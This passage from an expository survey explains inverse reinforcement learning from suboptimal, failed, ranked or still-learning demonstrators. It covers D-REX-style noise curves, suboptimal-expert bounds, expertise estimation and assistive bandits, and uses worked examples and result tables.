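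Chen and colleagues' fix estimates how quickly added noise worsens a policy's performance. It begins with an ordinary IRL method, which produces a rough reward function and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. A new reward network then learns to give each run the total reward that the curve predicts for its noise level. They also added noise while training the rough reward, to make it more reliable on bad runs.

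The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is perfect. It separates the effect of the curve from the effect of the improved runs.

| Robot | D-REX | D-REX with improved runs | Curve with D-REX's runs | Curve with improved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| One-legged hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

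For the hopper, nearly all the gain came from the improved runs. The four-legged robot needed both changes. The criticism of D-REX is correct, but fixing the flaw it identifies would have achieved little on its own.

Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's. This figure includes only successful shots, and the robot missed a quarter of the time.

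Noise remains a crude way of making bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay point out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) that its effect depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and that random actions do not cover every way of performing badly. When they degraded a policy in more systematic ways instead, the rewards they learned were at least as accurate. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks, and that D-REX treats all demonstrators as equally skilled.

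### Demonstrations labelled as failures

The simplest ranking has two levels, success and failure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson note that someone who learns a task by trial and error produces plenty of failures, and that failing on purpose can be easier than succeeding. Their method extends the 2010 version of maximum entropy IRL to find a policy whose average features match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures.

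Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a room. In the successful runs it moves slowly and keeps left of the table. In the failed runs it also keeps left but moves fast and spills the coffee. The successes alone don't show whether speed or side matters. The failures suggest that speed does, because the robot keeps left in both cases.

In tests on simulated and real robots, Shiarlis and colleagues found that their method learned faster and generalised better than the version that didn't use failed runs, especially when there were few successful ones. But someone has to supply the labels and the list of features, and the labels don't identify what went wrong. If all the failed runs had taken place in the evening, the robot might learn to avoid evenings.

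### Several imperfect demonstrators

A ranking shows which of two demonstrators is better, but not by how much. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, studied what an observer gains if she also knows an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss. For example, a racing team can watch its professional driver, test drivers and promising beginners, and may know roughly how far the others are behind the professional.

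Suppose the best driver always takes line A through a corner and a test driver takes line B, and afterwards the two drive identically. Each line is worth something between 0 and 1. From the best driver's choice, an observer can infer only that A is worth at least as much as B, which is true of half of all possible pairs of values. If the observer also knows that the test driver does at most 0.1 worse than the best driver, only 9.5% of the pairs remain possible.

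A second driver is most informative when they drive differently from the first but almost as well. A driver who copies the first would add no information, and neither would one who might be arbitrarily bad. Poiani and colleagues proved that a limit on how much worse the second demonstrator can be affects only the values of actions that this demonstrator takes and the best one avoids.

They assume that one of the demonstrators is optimal, but Kim and colleagues do not. Their method keeps every reward function that fits all the known limits. For example, two cooks might each make soup and pie for dinner. One burns the soup but bakes a good pie, while the other makes good soup but burns the pie. Ranking the cooks doesn't help if they are equally good. Averaging them suggests that nobody minds burnt food, because each dish is burnt half the time.

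Suppose the observer spreads a total reward of 1 over good soup, burnt soup, good pie and burnt pie, and knows that each cook loses at most 0.5. A constant reward is still possible. To exclude it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function under which the demonstrators beat some bad policy by the widest margin. Here the bad policy could be burning both dishes, so burnt food gets no reward. Good soup can then be worth at most 0.5, because otherwise the first cook would lose more than 0.5, and the same limit applies to good pie because of the second cook. Since the rewards total 1, each must be worth exactly 0.5, and the best dinner is good soup with good pie, which neither cook has made.

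In this example, the limits keep the observer from putting all the value on one dish, and she learns from the bad policy that burning is bad. That burning is bad is again a judgement about what counts as better.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which assume that the stated limits are true. The first is that the inferred rewards are nearly right if the limits are tight and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal demonstrator. The second holds even if nobody is nearly optimal, but it requires every seriously wrong reward function to conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit. This condition is demanding, but enough demonstrators with different strengths can meet it.

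The test of the second situation used a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Under the reward inferred from a single demonstrator, the truly best policy fell 0.39 short of the maximum. With twenty demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.04. For maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.55.

In another test, a small language model learned to judge arithmetic answers from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. It ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 75% of the time, while the maximum entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance. These results support the theory, though the demonstrators were artificial and their gaps in knowledge complemented one another. When the demonstrators' limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune, but the guarantees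 then no longer hold.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill from the demonstrations themselves. In their model, demonstrator i follows a Boltzmann policy with his own rationality parameter βᵢ and pursues the reward

rᵢ = r + εᵢ

where r is the goal that everyone shares and εᵢ is his personal bias. The method adjusts all of these together until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible. Careful demonstrators influence the estimate of r more than erratic ones, because the method weights each person's evidence by his β.

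This method needs neither a ranking nor limits, but it cannot detect a bias that everyone shares. Suppose three people value coffee over tea by 2, 3 and 4. The shared value could be 3, with biases of −1, 0 and 1, or 0, with biases of 2, 3 and 4. The three people would behave identically in both cases. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best-fitting r is not unique. The observer has to make a further assumption, such as that the biases average zero.

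### A person who is still finding out what he likes

The order in which demonstrations happen can also serve as a ranking. Brown and colleagues gave T-REX the robot runs in the order the learning program had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The results were mostly similar to those with the true ranking. When trained on the weakest demonstrations, the two-legged runner covered 51 units with this order and 47 with the true ranking.

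That program was given its reward function from the start and was learning how to get a high reward. A person may also be learning what he enjoys. Suppose a man joins a film service and watches a comedy or a thriller every evening. Thrillers are actually worth 1 more to him than comedies, but he has seen few thrillers and at first thinks they are worth 2 less. He chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using his current estimate of their values.

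One observer assumes that he has always known his tastes. The other knows his initial opinion and expects it to be halfway to the truth during evenings 11 to 20 and correct during evenings 21 to 30. Both observers initially consider it equally likely that thrillers are worth 1 more to him or 1 less.

| Evenings | Comedies | Thrillers | Odds if he always knew | Odds if he is learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
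| 1–10 | 9 | 1 | 3,000 to 1 for comedies | Even |
| 11–20 | 6 | 4 | 22,000 to 1 for comedies | 3.6 to 1 for thrillers |
| 21–30 | 2 | 8 | 55 to 1 for comedies | 1,400 to 1 for thrillers |

He watched more comedies over the whole month, so the first observer is still 98% sure that he prefers them. The second learns nothing from the first ten evenings, because he would have chosen comedies under either hypothesis, so her evidence comes from the later change in his choices. If he continues this way, the first observer will come to agree with her in about another week.

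The second observer assumes that the viewer's choices changed because he was learning. He may instead be tired of comedies, or the service may have started to promote thrillers. The assumption that later choices are better would also fail for someone who is losing self-control, such as a user who spends longer each month scrolling through a feed and increasingly regrets it.

### When the learner gets stuck

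Some people stop learning too early. Suppose comedies always give the man a reward of 5, and thrillers would give him 7 on average, but the first thriller he tries gives him only 3. If he always picks the genre with the better average so far, he never watches another thriller. His choices then show no trend, and a service that recommends what he watches most will keep him watching comedies, which give him 2 less per evening than thrillers would on average.

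Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that this can happen. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the only way to learn about an arm is to pull it. Here, a person requests an arm and a robot decides which one to pull. The person then sees the payout, but the robot sees only the requests. If the person already knows which arm is best and occasionally requests the wrong one by mistake, the robot can safely pull the arm requested most often. If the person is still learning and always requests the arm with the best average payout so far, the same rule may leave them both on a worse arm forever.

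Their remedy is for the robot to try every arm occasionally, but less and less often. The film service could show the man a thriller on evenings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise show him the genre he has requested most. He would eventually learn that he likes thrillers and start asking for them. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of bad choices then falls to zero, even if the robot never sees a payout, as long as the person requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

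Someone who is bad at learning can be easier to help than someone who is good at it. For example, a person who repeats an arm if it paid off and switches if it didn't will never settle on the best arm alone. But a robot can infer from this person's requests whether each pull paid off, so it can do as well as if it saw the payouts itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a person with a robot lost 3.5 in total compared with always pulling the best arm, while the best learner without help lost 3.2.

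The robot needs the right model of how the person learns. In another simulation, an observer inferred the payouts from a learner's first five choices. When the observer assumed that the learner already knew the best arm, its estimate was worse than its initial guess for three of the five kinds of learner tested. Assuming the wrong way of learning can also do harm. One simulated learner gained 2.1 from a robot with the right model, but lost about 2.2 with robots that assumed either of two other ways of learning, and 4.0 with a robot that assumed the learner already knew the payouts. All the learners were simple programs, so it remains unclear which model would suit real people.

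### What a learner's choices can reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies how much an observer can infer about someone's preferences without knowing exactly how that person learns. It considers two broad assumptions about the learner.

A *no-regret* learner may start badly, but his average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. Let f(T) be a limit on his total loss after T choices, with rewards between 0 and 1. An observer who always guesses that his latest choice is his favourite loses at most

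1 + f(T)

by acting on her guesses. If f(T) is √T, that is at most 11 after 100 choices and 101 after 10,000, so her average loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01.

The observer is not guaranteed to learn anything more. A man who orders curry every day may dislike everything else on the menu, or he may like all the dishes equally. He is a perfect no-regret learner in either case, so the observer can't tell from his orders what to bring him if the curry runs out. The paper proves that no method can avoid this problem for all such learners.

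The other kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and his estimates of the rewards approach the truth. As with the man who sometimes had water instead of coffee, his inferior choices show how much he likes each option. The observer can use

r(a) = (1/β) · log(share of choices that were a) + constant

and her average error shrinks towards zero once he has tried every option. It can shrink slowly if he rarely chooses some of them.

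This formula ignores the trend in the choices, so the observer needs no theory of how the film viewer learned, but she does need enough later choices to outweigh the early ones. After 30 evenings, the estimate is log(17/13), or 0.27, in favour of comedies. If he then chooses thrillers 73% of the time, as the Boltzmann formula predicts for his true tastes, he will have watched about 210 thrillers and 90 comedies after 300 evenings. The estimate is then 0.85 in favour of thrillers, close to the true value of 1.

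The man who gave up on thrillers after one bad film meets neither assumption. He loses 2 every evening, so his average loss never shrinks, and his low opinion of thrillers never improves. Watching him for longer would not help unless someone got him to try another thriller.
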